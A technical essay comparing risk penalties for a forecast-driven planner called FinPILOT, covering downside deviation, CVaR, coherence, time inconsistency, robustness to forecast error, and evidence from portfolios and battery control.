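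Physical limits produce more skew. The battery with room for exactly the 2 kWh of solar energy forecast stores less if there is a shortfall, but no more if there is a surplus. With a forecast error of 1 kWh, the stored energy has a standard deviation of 0.58 kWh and a downside deviation of 0.50 kWh. A quantity with the mirror-image distribution, which forecast errors can only increase, has the same standard deviation but a downside deviation of 0.30 kWh. A planner that penalizes standard deviation penalizes both equally.

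*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) gives an extreme case in which a trading program chooses between three assets. The third has a Pareto distribution, which never falls below 1 and occasionally produces gains so large that its variance is infinite. The scores below use a penalty weight of 1.

| Asset | Mean return | Mean minus downside deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
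|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 6 | 4 | −0.24 | −2 |
| Pareto, minimum 1 | 3 | 1.64 | −∞ |

The program trained with the downside penalty learned to choose the Pareto asset. The one trained with the standard deviation chose the first asset, although the Pareto asset is more likely to exceed any return above 1 and never pays less than 1.

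### What other measures ignore

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return within a chosen worst fraction of cases. The worst case is the single lowest return. Entropic risk replaces the mean return by

$$-\frac1\eta\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_k e^{-\eta J_k}\Big),$$

in which η controls the aversion to risk. When returns vary little, this is close to the mean minus η/2 times the variance. When they vary a lot, the exponential makes the lowest returns dominate the sum.

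The measures also differ in how many particles they need. The last column of the table gives the number of particles at which the standard error of the penalty is 5% of its size. The calculation uses large-sample formulas, treats each measure as a deduction from the mean, and assumes that returns are normally distributed with standard deviation s.

| Measure | What it ignores | Particles needed |
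|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Whether a deviation is a gain or a loss | 200 |
| Variance | Whether a deviation is a gain or a loss | 800 |
| Downside deviation | How the returns above the mean are distributed | 245 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | How the better 95% are distributed | 480 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | How the better 99% are distributed | 1,130 |
| Entropic risk, η = 1/s | Nothing entirely, but large gains count for little | 1,150 |
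| Entropic risk, η = 2/s | Nothing entirely, but large gains count for even less | 5,000 |
| Worst case | Everything except the lowest return | No fixed number |

Estimating variance to the same relative error takes four times as many particles as estimating standard deviation, only because squaring doubles the relative error. Downside deviation takes slightly more particles than standard deviation because about half of them contribute no shortfall. With FinPILOT's 512 particles, the standard error of downside deviation is about 3.5%. A CVaR penalty on the worst 5% of outcomes would depend on just 26 of those particles, and a penalty on the worst 1% would depend on about five.

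Adding particles tends to lower the worst-case return, which makes every risky plan look worse and unintentionally makes planning more conservative. For normally distributed returns, the lowest of a hundred particles is on average about one standard deviation further below the mean than the lowest of ten. The worst case and CVaR on the worst 40% also both give A and C a score of 4, ignoring C's chance of earning 9.

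Downside deviation has the opposite weakness. It can underweight a rare disaster because it includes every return below the mean, even those only slightly below it. Suppose one particle in a thousand loses 100 and all the others earn 1. The downside deviation is about 3.2, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty lowers the plan's score by only 0.32, whereas scoring by the worst case would reject the plan. A planner that draws only 512 particles will miss the disaster about 60% of the time.

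### Coherence

Financial theorists have a standard set of conditions for a sensible measure of risk, which Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999. A measure that meets all four is coherent. Restated for a score that a planner maximizes, the conditions are:

- If one plan does at least as well as another in every future, it must not score lower (monotonicity).
- Adding a fixed amount to every return raises the score by that amount (translation invariance).
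- Doubling every return doubles the score (positive homogeneity).
- A mixture of two plans' returns scores at least as well as the same mixture of their scores, so diversifying never counts against a plan (convexity).

The mean minus λ times the downside deviation meets all four conditions for any λ from 0 to 1. The upper limit comes from the particle weights in the gradient. The average shortfall m can never exceed d, so when λ is at most 1, the weight 1 − λm/d cannot be negative, and raising the return on any particle never lowers the score. The weights also form a probability distribution over the particles, which connects the penalty to planning for the worst among a set of possible distributions.

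Monotonicity is no longer guaranteed when λ exceeds 1. The planner violates it by preferring A to C at λ = 1.12, and with 512 particles a similar pair of plans violates it at λ just above 1.001. A standard-deviation penalty violates it at any positive weight, because a sufficiently rare gain increases the standard deviation by more than it increases the mean.

Semivariance fails homogeneity because it scales with the square of returns, so the choice between two plans can depend on the currency unit. If returns are in dollars and λ is 0.1, a semivariance penalty subtracts 0.5 from plan B's mean of 5, and B scores higher than A. In cents, B's mean is 500 and its semivariance is 50,000, so the penalty is 5,000 and A scores higher. The penalty also becomes stricter as a trader's portfolio grows, because doubling the portfolio doubles the mean profit but quadruples the semivariance. FinPILOT simulates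 from the portfolio's current dollar value, so it takes the square root of the semivariance to keep the balance between profit and risk constant as the portfolio grows.

Entropic risk is monotonic but also depends on the unit unless η changes with it. CVaR and the worst case are coherent. Coherence rules out some foolish choices, but it does not determine how cautious a planner should be, since both the plain mean and the worst case are coherent.

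### When replanning overturns the plan

A penalty on total return can make a planner choose a plan and later abandon it, even if its forecast was right and its objective has not changed. This is called time inconsistency. One cause is that the planner measures shortfalls from an average that changes as events unfold.

Suppose evening prices are equally likely to be low or high, and a battery controller does not know at noon which they will be. If they are low, it earns nothing. If they are high, it can sell immediately for $10 or wait for a peak that is equally likely to pay $8 or $13. The controller's penalty weight is 0.5.

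| Plan for high prices | Score at noon | Score once prices are high |
|---|---|---|
| Sell immediately | 3.23 | 10.00 |
| Wait for the peak | 3.39 | 9.62 |

At noon, waiting is the better plan. Both $8 and $13 are above the overall average of $5.25, so the difference between them adds nothing directly to the penalty. Once the controller observes that prices are high, the average for waiting is $10.50, and $8 becomes a shortfall. Selling immediately now scores higher than waiting, so the controller makes the choice it rejected at noon. If keeping the option to wait required a fee, the controller would pay up to 16 cents for it at noon and then never use it.

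A planner that uses model predictive control recalculates after every step, so it can make such reversals. FinPILOT computes a new average every day from that day's portfolio value, so yesterday's loss no longer counts as a shortfall. A small λ makes reversals less likely. At λ = 0.1, the battery controller waits for the peak in both calculations.

One remedy is to apply the risk measure at every step, to the immediate reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. Tamar, Chow and colleagues derived policy gradients for such nested measures. In the battery example, a nested planner would sell immediately, and its plan at noon would already include that sale. But nesting can make the planner far more cautious. If fifty days have independent, normally distributed profits with the same downside deviation, good and bad days partly cancel in the total. The nested measure adds up all fifty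 daily penalties, so for the same λ its penalty is about seven times as large as one applied to the total profit.

Measuring shortfalls from a fixed target instead of the mean does not by itself remove the inconsistency. With a target of $10, the battery controller would still choose to wait at noon and to sell once prices are high. The square root makes the penalty for a shortfall in one future depend on the shortfalls in the others, including futures that events later rule out. The inconsistency disappears if the planner also keeps track of what it has already earned and penalizes the average shortfall or average squared shortfall below the target, without the square root. The designer then has to choose the target, and may set it so low that the penalty never applies. Entropic risk avoids reversals when there is no discounting, because past earnings multiply every exponential in the sum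 by the same factor, so the ranking of future plans does not change.

### From Markowitz to policy gradients

Harry Markowitz founded modern portfolio theory in 1952 by balancing a portfolio's mean return against its variance. In a 1959 book he proposed semivariance as an alternative, penalizing only the bad deviations, and he later called it the more plausible measure of risk. His theory covered a single investment period, and extending it to a sequence of decisions took much longer, partly because of the moving average.

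Dynamic programming, the standard method for sequential problems, works backwards from the last step and relies on the best later choices not depending on earlier luck. Penalizing or limiting variance breaks this condition. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) cites a proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that maximizing mean return under a limit on variance is computationally intractable in general, even with a perfect model. The paper illustrates one source of the difficulty with two decisions that each earn either 1 or −1. Fixed choices give a total of −2, 0 or 2 with no variance. Averaging a total of 1 requires choosing at random, which creates variance, so a search may have to pass through worse policies to get from one good policy to another.

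Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor therefore settled for local improvement. Their method simulates complete runs of a policy, uses them to estimate how the mean and variance would change with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Three years later, Tamar, Chow and colleagues extended this approach to every coherent risk measure, including the mean with a semideviation penalty. Their gradient includes a term for how the mean itself changes with the parameters, which FinPILOT omits.

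These methods estimate gradients differently from FinPILOT. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, changing the policy changes which runs are likely, so they give each simulated run a weight based on its return and make the actions in high-weighted runs more probable. These estimates are noisy, and the experiment with three assets used 10,000 samples for every update. FinPILOT's price paths stay fixed when the policy changes, so it can differentiate the profit on each path directly.

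Spooner and Savani (2020), in *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints*, tried to reduce the number of samples by learning the risk at each step instead of after complete runs. They replaced the squared shortfall with the average unsquared shortfall below a target. The shortfall of a total is never larger than the sum of the shortfalls of its parts, so the sum of the shortfalls at each step gave them an upper bound on the shortfall of the whole run. On the same three assets, their program settled on the Pareto asset after about 5,000 samples, compared with the roughly 100,000 they attribute to the earlier method.

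That comparison makes the bound look better than it would over many steps, because choosing an asset is a single step and there are no daily shortfalls to add up. Over fifty days of independent, normally distributed returns, the sum of the daily shortfalls is about seven times the average shortfall of the total return. The bound therefore penalizes daily ups and downs that largely cancel by the end. In a separate portfolio problem with many steps, tightening the limit on the bound reduced the shortfalls, though it also lowered the mean return, so the approximation can still be useful.

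Ma and colleagues also penalized individual rewards, measuring the semivariance of each step's reward around the long-run average. Their method converts the problem into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. It adjusts every reward using the current average, improves the policy a little, and recalculates the average. In a portfolio of two assets and cash, the semivariance penalty produced higher mean returns than a variance penalty, even after they doubled the semivariance penalty's weight to make the two equally strong for symmetric returns. On a simulated two-legged robot with noise, stronger penalties made the robot take smaller steps and avoid unsafe positions. Without a penalty, it risked falling in pursuit of larger gains.

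Luo and colleagues compared nine measures of spread under the same learning method. In a small maze, the shortest path crossed a square with a random reward, and a slightly longer path avoided it. Variance and semivariance gave such noisy gradients that learning was unstable, because squaring the return magnifies extreme runs. With the other seven measures, including semideviation, the agent learned to take the longer path, although some were less reliable when the random reward was far from normally distributed. Semideviation also worked over a wider range of penalty weights than most of the other measures. These results support taking the square root of the semivariance, as does the argument from coherence.

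In a simulated moon landing, Luo and colleagues added symmetric random rewards with a standard deviation of 100 for touching down on the right-hand side. Programs with semideviation or CVaR penalties landed on the left more than 80% of the time, and those with a standard-deviation penalty less than 60%. Semideviation and standard deviation would rank the landing sides identically if symmetric noise dominated the total return, so the gap between their results may come from noisier gradients, the choice of settings, or skew that crashes add to the returns. CVaR needs more samples for a precise estimate, but it still did slightly better than semideviation with only 30 landings per update.

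## Which forecast errors the penalty can and cannot guard against

The penalty protects a plan against some kinds of error in today's forecast but not others. Which kinds is easiest to work out when the return depends linearly on the forecast.

### The penalty as a worst-case forecast

Let f̂ be a list of predicted quantities, such as the price changes of several shares, and let f be their actual values. Let w be the plan's exposures, meaning how much it earns per unit of each quantity. The plan's return is then w·f. FinPILOT's simulation approximately follows this formula when allocations are fixed and trading is free.

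The particles add normal noise with covariance σ²Σ to f̂, so the simulated returns are normal with mean w·f̂ and standard deviation σ√(wᵀΣw). The downside deviation of these symmetric returns is smaller by a factor of √2, so the penalized score is

$$w\cdot\hat f-\frac{\lambda\sigma}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\,.$$

Now suppose a planner uses no particles and no penalty. It scores each plan on the worst forecast within some distance of f̂, where the allowed forecasts form an ellipsoid:

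$$(f-\hat f)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\hat f)\le r^2$$

With a single quantity, this is every value within r standard deviations of the forecast. With several, the ellipsoid is longer in the directions in which past errors were larger. To find the worst forecast, write f = f̂ + Lz, where LLᵀ = Σ as before. The constraint becomes |z| ≤ r, and the return becomes w·f̂ + (Lᵀw)·z. This is lowest when z has length r and points directly against Lᵀw, and the return is then

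$$w\cdot\hat f-r\,|L^\top w|=w\cdot\hat f-r\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\,.$$

The two scores are identical when r = λσ/√2. In the linear case, planning with the downside penalty is therefore the same as planning for the worst forecast in an ellipsoid with a radius of λσ/√2 standard deviations of forecast error.

With a noise scale of 1 and a penalty weight λ of 0.10, the radius is about 0.07, which is a small hedge. If a plan is chosen in advance and the forecast errors are normal with mean zero and covariance Σ, the plan's return falls below its unpenalized score 50% of the time and below its penalized score 47% of the time. Reducing the 47% to 5% would take a λ of about 2.3, but the score is coherent only for λ up to 1. At λ = 1, the return falls below the penalized score 24% of the time.

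For a fully invested portfolio with independent daily errors of 1%, the standard deviation over fifty days is 7.1%, and the penalty is 0.5% of the portfolio's value. Lowering every day's predicted return by 0.01 percentage points would have the same effect on the score.

Even a penalty that is small relative to the forecast error can reject many trades if the forecaster is weak, because the predicted gains are small too. In a one-day choice between one share and cash, the planner buys the share only if its predicted gain exceeds 0.07 standard deviations of the forecast error. The predictions of FinPILOT's share forecaster typically vary by only 0.13 standard deviations of that error. If they are normally distributed around zero, the penalty rejects about 42% of the shares with a positive predicted gain. It does not change the size of the remaining bets, because doubling a position doubles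 both its predicted gain and its penalty.

Only the product λσ matters here, so halving the noise σ and doubling the penalty weight λ leaves every score unchanged. This no longer holds when returns are nonlinear, because σ then also affects the mean return.

### From nearby forecasts to nearby distributions

A more general result needs neither a linear return nor normal noise. Keep the K particles as they are, but let their probabilities move from 1/K to other values q_k. The χ² divergence measures the size of the change, and ρ is the limit on it:

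$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K (Kq_k-1)^2\le\rho$$

The lowest mean return that any such probabilities can produce is

$$\bar J-\sqrt\rho\,s\,,\qquad\text{provided that}\quad \sqrt\rho\,(J_{\max}-\bar J)\le s ,$$

where s is the standard deviation of returns across the particles and J_max is the highest return. The worst probabilities decrease in a straight line as the return rises, and the condition stops the best particle's probability from falling below zero. So penalizing the standard deviation amounts to planning for the worst distribution near the simulated one, an approach called distributionally robust optimization.

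The condition matters for plans with rare gains. Plan C from the earlier example returns 4, 4, 4, 4 or 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the result holds for √ρ up to 0.5. At 0.5, the worst distribution assigns zero probability to the 9, and the score is 4. A penalty weight of 1 gives a score of 3, but no distribution over these five returns has a mean that low. Beyond the limit, the penalized score is only a lower bound on the worst case.

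Duchi and Namkoong (2019) studied this link for learning from samples. In their version, the radius shrinks as the sample grows, so the penalized average becomes a cautious estimate of the true mean. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2018) penalized distance from the original distribution instead of limiting it. For small amounts of caution, their approach approximately amounts to a penalty on variance for a wide class of smooth divergences. Entropic risk is the case where the divergence is Kullback–Leibler.

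The relevant sample for a planner is the record of past forecast errors, which for FinPILOT covers one validation year. The particles are drawn from a noise model that the planner already has, so drawing more of them adds no knowledge about the forecaster. A penalty with λ = 0.10 equals 1.6 standard errors of a mean over 512 particles, which is roughly what a cautious statistician would deduct for the randomness of the draws alone, before considering whether the noise model is right.

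For λ up to 1, the downside penalty also gives a worst case over reweighted particles, with the worst-case weights appearing in its exact gradient. With normal returns and λ = 0.10, a particle two standard deviations below the mean counts 23% more than average, and every particle above the mean counts 6% less. Reweighting changes only the probabilities of futures already in the particles, so it can make bad ones more likely but cannot add new ones.

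### A test on robots with the wrong mass

Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation*, tested the idea on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Their program learned the whole distribution of returns for each action and favoured actions for which the mean minus α times the standard deviation was high. They trained every policy on a robot of normal mass and tested it at half to twice that mass.

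With a suitable penalty weight α, the policies coped better with the changed mass than those from soft actor-critic, a standard method that earlier work had found to be robust. The best values of α were about 5 for the hopper and 2 for the walker. Too large a value could reduce average performance, as it did on the half-cheetah. These results show that a good α exists for each robot, but they would be stronger evidence if α had been chosen before the tests.

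The theory explains less of this success than it seems to. Clavier and colleagues derive their penalty from the χ² result under a condition that never allows α above 1, but the weights that worked were 2 and 5. (Their formula multiplies the standard deviation by α where the derivation gives √α, but the weights are too large either way.) With weights this large, the objective is at best a lower bound on the worst case.

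The test also does not match the theory. The simulator's physics is deterministic, so the spread in returns comes mainly from varied starting positions and the policy's random actions. Reweighting runs on a robot of normal mass cannot produce a run on one twice as heavy. The penalty probably helped indirectly, because a policy with steady returns tends to avoid positions from which a small disturbance would topple the robot, and that safety margin also helps when the mass differs from its training value. The penalty also made training more stable and raised average returns on the hopper and the walker, which fits this explanation, although Clavier and colleagues do not explain the effect. They describe the method as a heuristic and have no proof that it converges.

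### Errors that every particle shares

Suppose the forecast overestimates each quantity by a constant amount, and let b be the vector of these amounts. The simulated return on every particle is then too high by w·b, and so is the mean. Each particle's distance from the mean therefore does not change, and neither does the penalty.

The penalized score still exceeds the plan's true mean return unless

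$$w\cdot b\le r\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\,.$$

This holds for every possible plan only if b lies within the ellipsoid, that is, if bᵀΣ⁻¹b ≤ r². For one share with independent daily errors of 1%, a penalty weight of 0.10 covers a constant bias of up to 0.01 percentage points a day. Covering a bias of 0.1 points a day would take a weight of 1. That larger bias adds up to 5% over fifty days, but it would be hard to detect in a validation year because the average of 250 daily errors has a standard error of 0.06 points.

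When the bias is larger than that, the penalty can make the choice worse. Suppose a planner with a penalty weight of 0.10 is choosing between two currencies for the next fifty days. One floats freely. The other's central bank lets it rise slowly and steadily, but there is a 5% chance that the bank will abandon this policy and the currency will end 20 percentage points lower. This did not happen in the validation year, so no particle includes it, and the forecast for the managed currency is 1 point too high on average. The forecast for the floating currency is 0.2 points too high.

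| Currency | Predicted gain | Standard deviation across particles | Penalized score | True mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating | 1.0% | 6% | 0.58% | 0.8% |
| Managed | 0.8% | 1% | 0.73% | −0.2% |

Without the penalty, the planner buys the floating currency and gains 0.8% on average. With it, the planner buys the managed currency and loses 0.2%. If the planner can split the money between them and their errors are independent, the penalty raises the managed currency's share from zero to about 89%. The calm validation year both lowered the measured spread and kept the risk out of the data, so the penalty moved the planner towards the currency with the larger hidden bias. If 5% of the particles had included the fall, the simulated mean would have been −0.2%, and the planner would have rejected the managed currency even without the penalty.

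The penalty reduces exposure to a shared error when the same positions create both the exposure and the spread. If the forecast is too high for the whole stock market, moving half of a portfolio into cash halves both the overestimate and the spread. Diversifying among shares reduces the spread but not the shared overestimate. Suppose the forecast overrates each of thirty shares by 1 point, and their other errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10%. The penalty on a single share is 0.71 points, which offsets most of the overestimate. For an equal mix of all thirty, the penalty is only 0.13 points, while the overestimate is still 1 point.

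The penalty can account for a shared error only if the planner lets that error differ between particles, for example by giving each particle its own offset that persists over the whole horizon. This adds the variance of the offset to Σ. The designer then has to decide how large the offset might be, often with little data. An ensemble supplies such differences automatically, but only where its members disagree, and members trained on the same data can all err in the same direction.

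### Errors that change the decision

The exposures w also determine which errors matter. If a plan's return does not depend on a variable, an error in that variable does no harm, and noise on it adds nothing to the penalty. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how much a model's accuracy and usefulness can diverge for this reason.

Wang and colleagues ran their test in a small grid world where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve state variables mattered, including the agent's position and whether it held the key. The other six, including a color and the position of a wandering object, had no effect. They added random noise to the predictions of a perfect model at every step, using 48 combinations of noise on the relevant and irrelevant variables. The planner looked four moves ahead and replanned after every move.

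Two of these models had almost the same total prediction error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had noise only on irrelevant variables, and its planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as with a perfect model. In the second, most of the error was in the relevant variables, and the planner reached the goal in 37% of episodes. Across all 48 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.32, compared with −0.98 for error in the relevant variables alone.

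Small relevant errors did no harm either, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest cell. The success rate was still 97% when position noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 cells per step, but it fell to 85% at 0.2 cells and 46% at 0.3. Noise that persisted from step to step was sometimes less harmful than independent noise, because each new plan started from the true state.

These results favor calculating a penalty from returns, as FinPILOT does, over penalizing uncertainty in the predicted states, because the latter would treat the two models with equal total error alike. They also count against setting the noise scale by a model's overall accuracy, because an average over many irrelevant variables can make the spread of the particles far too wide or too narrow in the directions that affect the plan. Which variables are relevant depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues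 made the color decide which of two goals was safe, a model with noise on the color dropped from 97% to 82%, and the agent walked into the dangerous goal in 35 of 240 episodes.

Relevant noise probably did more damage here than it would to a planner with many particles. This planner ran each of its 256 possible move sequences with a single draw of noise and chose the one with the best result, so it was fully exposed to the optimizer's curse. Averaging over many draws would remove much of that damage, but not a bias in the forecasts.

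Wang and colleagues found such a bias in a model trained on 12,000 random moves. Random moves rarely pick up the key, so the model never properly learned the effect of picking it up. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for holding the key, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the simulated door opened only above 0.5. Every simulated route to the goal therefore ended at a closed door, and the agent never succeeded. The model's average error on this variable was still slightly lower than that of a model trained on better data, because pickups were also rare in the test data.

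Wang and colleagues ran this model without added noise. Had they added it, the noise and the penalty would probably have worked in opposite directions. Normal noise matched to the average error on this variable has a standard deviation of about 0.26, enough to lift the prediction above 0.5 in roughly 12% of particles. This would have given the planner some reason to fetch the key. But the penalty would have counted only against fetching it, because returns from fetching it would vary between particles, while staying put would return zero on all of them. At λ = 0.10, the deduction would be too small to change the choice.

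Measuring only the relevant error did not solve the problem for learned models. Of seven learned models, the one with the lowest relevant error succeeded in only 4% of episodes, because its predictions drifted away from its training data. An attempt to estimate from data which variables were relevant also failed, assigning about 40% of the total weight to variables that had no effect. The relevant variables were known by construction in the grid world, but somebody has to specify them for share prices or a robot's camera images.

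### Forecasts that are right on average

A forecast can have an average error of zero and still overrate every plan the controller chooses. Suppose the predicted evening price of electricity is 2 cents too high on sunny days and 2 cents too low on cloudy days, and the two kinds are equally common. A battery controller that sells on sunny evenings and buys on cloudy ones will overrate its plan by 2 cents per kilowatt-hour every time. Noise fitted to all the days together has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cents, so with λ = 0.10 the penalty deducts 0.14 cents per kilowatt-hour.

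Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, gives the general condition. Let V be the forecast, Y the outcome, and g the effect of one unit of the forecast quantity on the value of the chosen plan. The average error in that plan's predicted value is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,g\,(Y-V)\,]\,,$$

which can differ from zero even when the average of Y − V is zero, because g changes with the situation and the chosen plan.

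To measure how much such errors hurt performance, Preciado simulated a controller pushing an object towards a target while one of two winds blows. The forecast is the probability that the wind will push the object towards a position limit. The controller chooses six pushes in advance and carries them all out, and the cost depends on the distance from the target, the speed and the effort. The 240 possible situations combine different positions, speeds and forecasts.

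In the first experiment, Preciado constructed the forecast error adversarially. The error averaged exactly zero at each forecast value, so an ordinary calibration check would not detect it, but among cases with the same forecast value it varied with the sensitivity of the controller's plan. Planning with the true probabilities would have lowered the expected cost by only 0.13%. A correction fitted to 10,000 recorded episodes lowered it by 0.12%. Across 200 repetitions with new data, the correction always reduced the expected cost, but it raised the risk of crossing the position limit in 115 repetitions and lowered it in 84.

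Planning for the worse of the two winds raised the expected cost much more, to 11% above the ordinary controller's. That increase is about ninety times what perfect knowledge of the probabilities would have saved. It also lowered the chance of crossing the limit from 5.8% to 4.4%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the damage from crossing the limit, which the cost function left out.

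Preciado did not test a penalty on spread, but a short calculation shows that it would suit this kind of forecast better than it suits a biased price. Let s be the difference in a plan's return between the two winds, and p the predicted probability of the wind that is worse for that plan. If the true probability is p + δ, the plan's mean return is lower than predicted by sδ. Its downside deviation is s(1 − p)√p, so the penalty covers the error whenever

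$$\delta\le\lambda(1-p)\sqrt p\,.$$

The difference s cancels because a plan that depends more on the wind has both a larger exposure to the error and a larger spread. With λ = 0.10, the penalty covers an underestimate of up to 3.5 percentage points when the forecast is 50%, and up to 2.1 points when the forecast is 5%. It covers no underestimate when the forecast is zero, which was the problem with the managed currency.

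The second experiment used an error that nobody had designed to do harm. Preciado trained a simple forecaster on 20,000 simulated episodes but left out the object's position and speed, both of which affected the probability of wind in the simulation. In an ordinary calibration check, predicted and actual frequencies again differed little, by about half a percentage point on average. But the controller underestimated the cost of its chosen plans by 4.1%.

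A correction based on the controller's sensitivity reduced the actual cost by 2.6%. A general correction of the same size, which used only the forecaster's input signal, the position and the speed, reduced it by 3.2% and did better in all 200 repetitions. The comparison probably overstates the general correction's advantage, because its terms closely matched the artificial world's formula. Still, the result suggests that a designer who suspects a missing variable should first try adding it to the forecast.

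The hidden bias also depended on how common each situation was. The average underestimate rose from 0.12 to 0.22 cost units when fast starts became more frequent, and fell to 0.03 when slow starts did, although the forecaster, the plans and the wind's probability in each situation stayed the same. Noise fitted to a validation sample reflects that sample's mix of situations, so it can understate the error in a different mix even with the same forecaster. Both of Preciado's corrections kept the average error below 0.015 over the whole range, but each was fitted to 10,000 independent episodes, far more than a year of daily trading would provide.

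## Evidence from portfolios, energy and water management

Fund managers, building operators and dam operators also act on outside forecasts, and some have hedged against forecast error for decades. Their methods differ in what they perturb and what they penalize. Most reported gains are small, and in some tests forecast errors could do little harm even without hedging.

### Averaging portfolios instead of scores

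Under Markowitz's theory, an investor uses a program to calculate the best mix of assets from their predicted returns and covariance matrix. The program treats both inputs as exact, so a small change in one predicted return can move much of the money from one asset to another. Richard Michaud proposed a remedy in his book *Efficient Asset Management* (1998). His method simulates many return histories of the same length as the real one, estimates the inputs from each, finds the best portfolio for each set of inputs, and averages these portfolios.

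The alternative histories resemble particles, but FinPILOT scores one policy on all its particles, whereas Michaud's method finds a separate optimum for each history and averages the decisions. For example, suppose an investor wants the higher return from two equally risky funds. The forecast return is 1 percentage point higher for the first fund, and the error in that difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. An ordinary optimizer puts all the money in the first fund. The first fund has the higher return in 69% of the perturbed forecasts, so the resampled portfolio puts 69% of the money in it and 31% in the second. Averaging works for portfolios because a mix of two permitted portfolios is usually permitted too. It would fail for a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, because the average of the two routes runs into the obstacle.

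Resampling can also increase holdings of uncertain assets, whereas a penalty reduces them. Suppose an investor holds each share in proportion to its predicted gain and cannot bet against a share. If the predicted gain is zero, the ordinary holding is zero. Resampling adds noise to the ideal holding, here with a standard deviation of 10% of the portfolio. Half the draws are negative and are set to zero, and the other half average 8%, so the resampled holding is 4%. Doubling the noise doubles the resampled holding to 8%. If the investor could bet against the share, the positive and negative draws would cancel and the resampled holding would stay at zero.

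In *Resampled Frontiers Versus Diffuse Bayes*, Markowitz and Usmen (2003) tested Michaud's method in a simulated contest against Bayesian statistics with a diffuse prior, which assumes almost nothing in advance. A referee set up ten "truths", each a full set of expected returns and covariances for eight asset classes, and generated 100 return histories from each. The two players saw only the histories, and the referee scored their portfolios against the truth. Michaud's method had the better average score for all ten truths at each of three levels of risk aversion.

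Harvey, Liechty and Liechty (2008) repeated the contest in *Bayes vs. Resampling* and traced the original result to the Bayesian player's calculation. That player has to average over all plausible inputs, which for eight assets means 8 expected returns and 36 variances and covariances, and the original experiment had used only a rough approximation of this average. With a more standard algorithm, the results differed sharply, and resampling no longer won every time. If the true values follow the player's prior and the calculation is exact, no method that sees the same data can beat the Bayesian player on average, so thirty defeats in a row were a reason to suspect the prior or the calculation.

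Neither comparison included the simplest alternative, putting the same amount in every asset. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested an equal split against 14 optimizing methods on seven datasets. None of the methods, including several designed to cope with estimation error, was consistently better than the equal split out of sample. For 25 assets, they estimated that an ordinary optimizer would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split.

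### Scenario trees for a battery

In *Robust stochastic optimal control via variance penalization*, Malisani, Spagnol and Smis-Michel (2024) simulated a battery in a commercial building in Solaize, France, using two years of measured electricity consumption and solar production. The building paid the day-ahead market price for electricity and earned nothing for any surplus it sent to the grid. Once a day, the controller generated 100 scenarios for consumption and 100 for solar production over the next 24 hours. Each value in a scenario depended partly on the one before, so high consumption tended to last for a while, whereas FinPILOT's noise is independent from day to day. The controller then reduced each set to 15 representative scenarios and paired every consumption scenario with every solar scenario, giving 225 possible futures.

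These futures form a scenario tree. Two futures that look the same up to a certain time must have the same decisions up to that time, because a real controller could not yet tell them apart. A planner that optimizes each future separately plans as if it knew which one would occur. Suppose a battery holds 1 kWh that can be sold for 20 cents at five o'clock or kept until eight, when the price is equally likely to be 10 or 40 cents. Optimizing the two futures separately yields 20 cents if the later price is 10 and 40 cents if it is 40, an average of 30. A real controller has to choose at five between a certain 20 cents and an average of 25.

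Hindsight distorts a risk-averse score even more. With a downside penalty weight of 0.5, waiting scores 19.7 cents, so a cautious trader should sell at five for 20 cents. The hindsight plan scores 26.5 cents because it has a higher average and avoids the worst outcome.

Reducing 100 scenarios to 15 also loses information. Malisani and colleagues chose the 15 to keep their probability distribution close to the original. This measure of closeness gives an extra kilowatt of consumption the same weight whether electricity is cheap or expensive at the time. Some differences between scenarios matter more than others, just as some forecast errors do, so a scenario tree built for control would keep the scenarios that require different battery schedules, even if they look alike overall.

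### A penalty on changing the schedule

Malisani and colleagues were concerned that a plan could fit its 225 futures too closely, a problem they link to the optimizer's curse. They therefore added a variance penalty. If x is the battery's charging schedule, which can differ between futures, and x̄ is its average over them, the controller minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar x\|^2 .$$

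The penalty applies to variation in the decision, whereas FinPILOT's applies to variation in the return. For example, a building might use either 4 or 8 kW, with equal probability. If the battery supplies nothing in the first case and 4 kW in the second, the building draws 4 kW from the grid either way. The bill is certain, but the battery schedule varies, so the plan is penalized. If the battery always supplies 2 kW, the building draws 2 or 6 kW. The average bill is the same but uncertain, and the plan is not penalized. The controller therefore favors the second plan, although it would favor the first if the penalty were on the spread of costs. As α grows, the controller approaches a fixed schedule that does not respond to observations made during the day.

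The table gives the reduction in the electricity bill over two years, compared with having no battery.

| Controller | Futures considered | New optimization | Bill reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 1 | Every 30 minutes | 7.30% |
| Scenario tree, no penalty | 225 | Every 24 hours | 7.13% |
| Scenario tree with penalty | 225 | Every 24 hours | 7.95% |

The last two controllers differ only in the penalty, which increased the savings by about 11%. Without the penalty, considering 225 futures was slightly worse than considering one and optimizing more often. The two tree controllers could still react between optimizations because they used the latest readings to select the right part of the daily plan.

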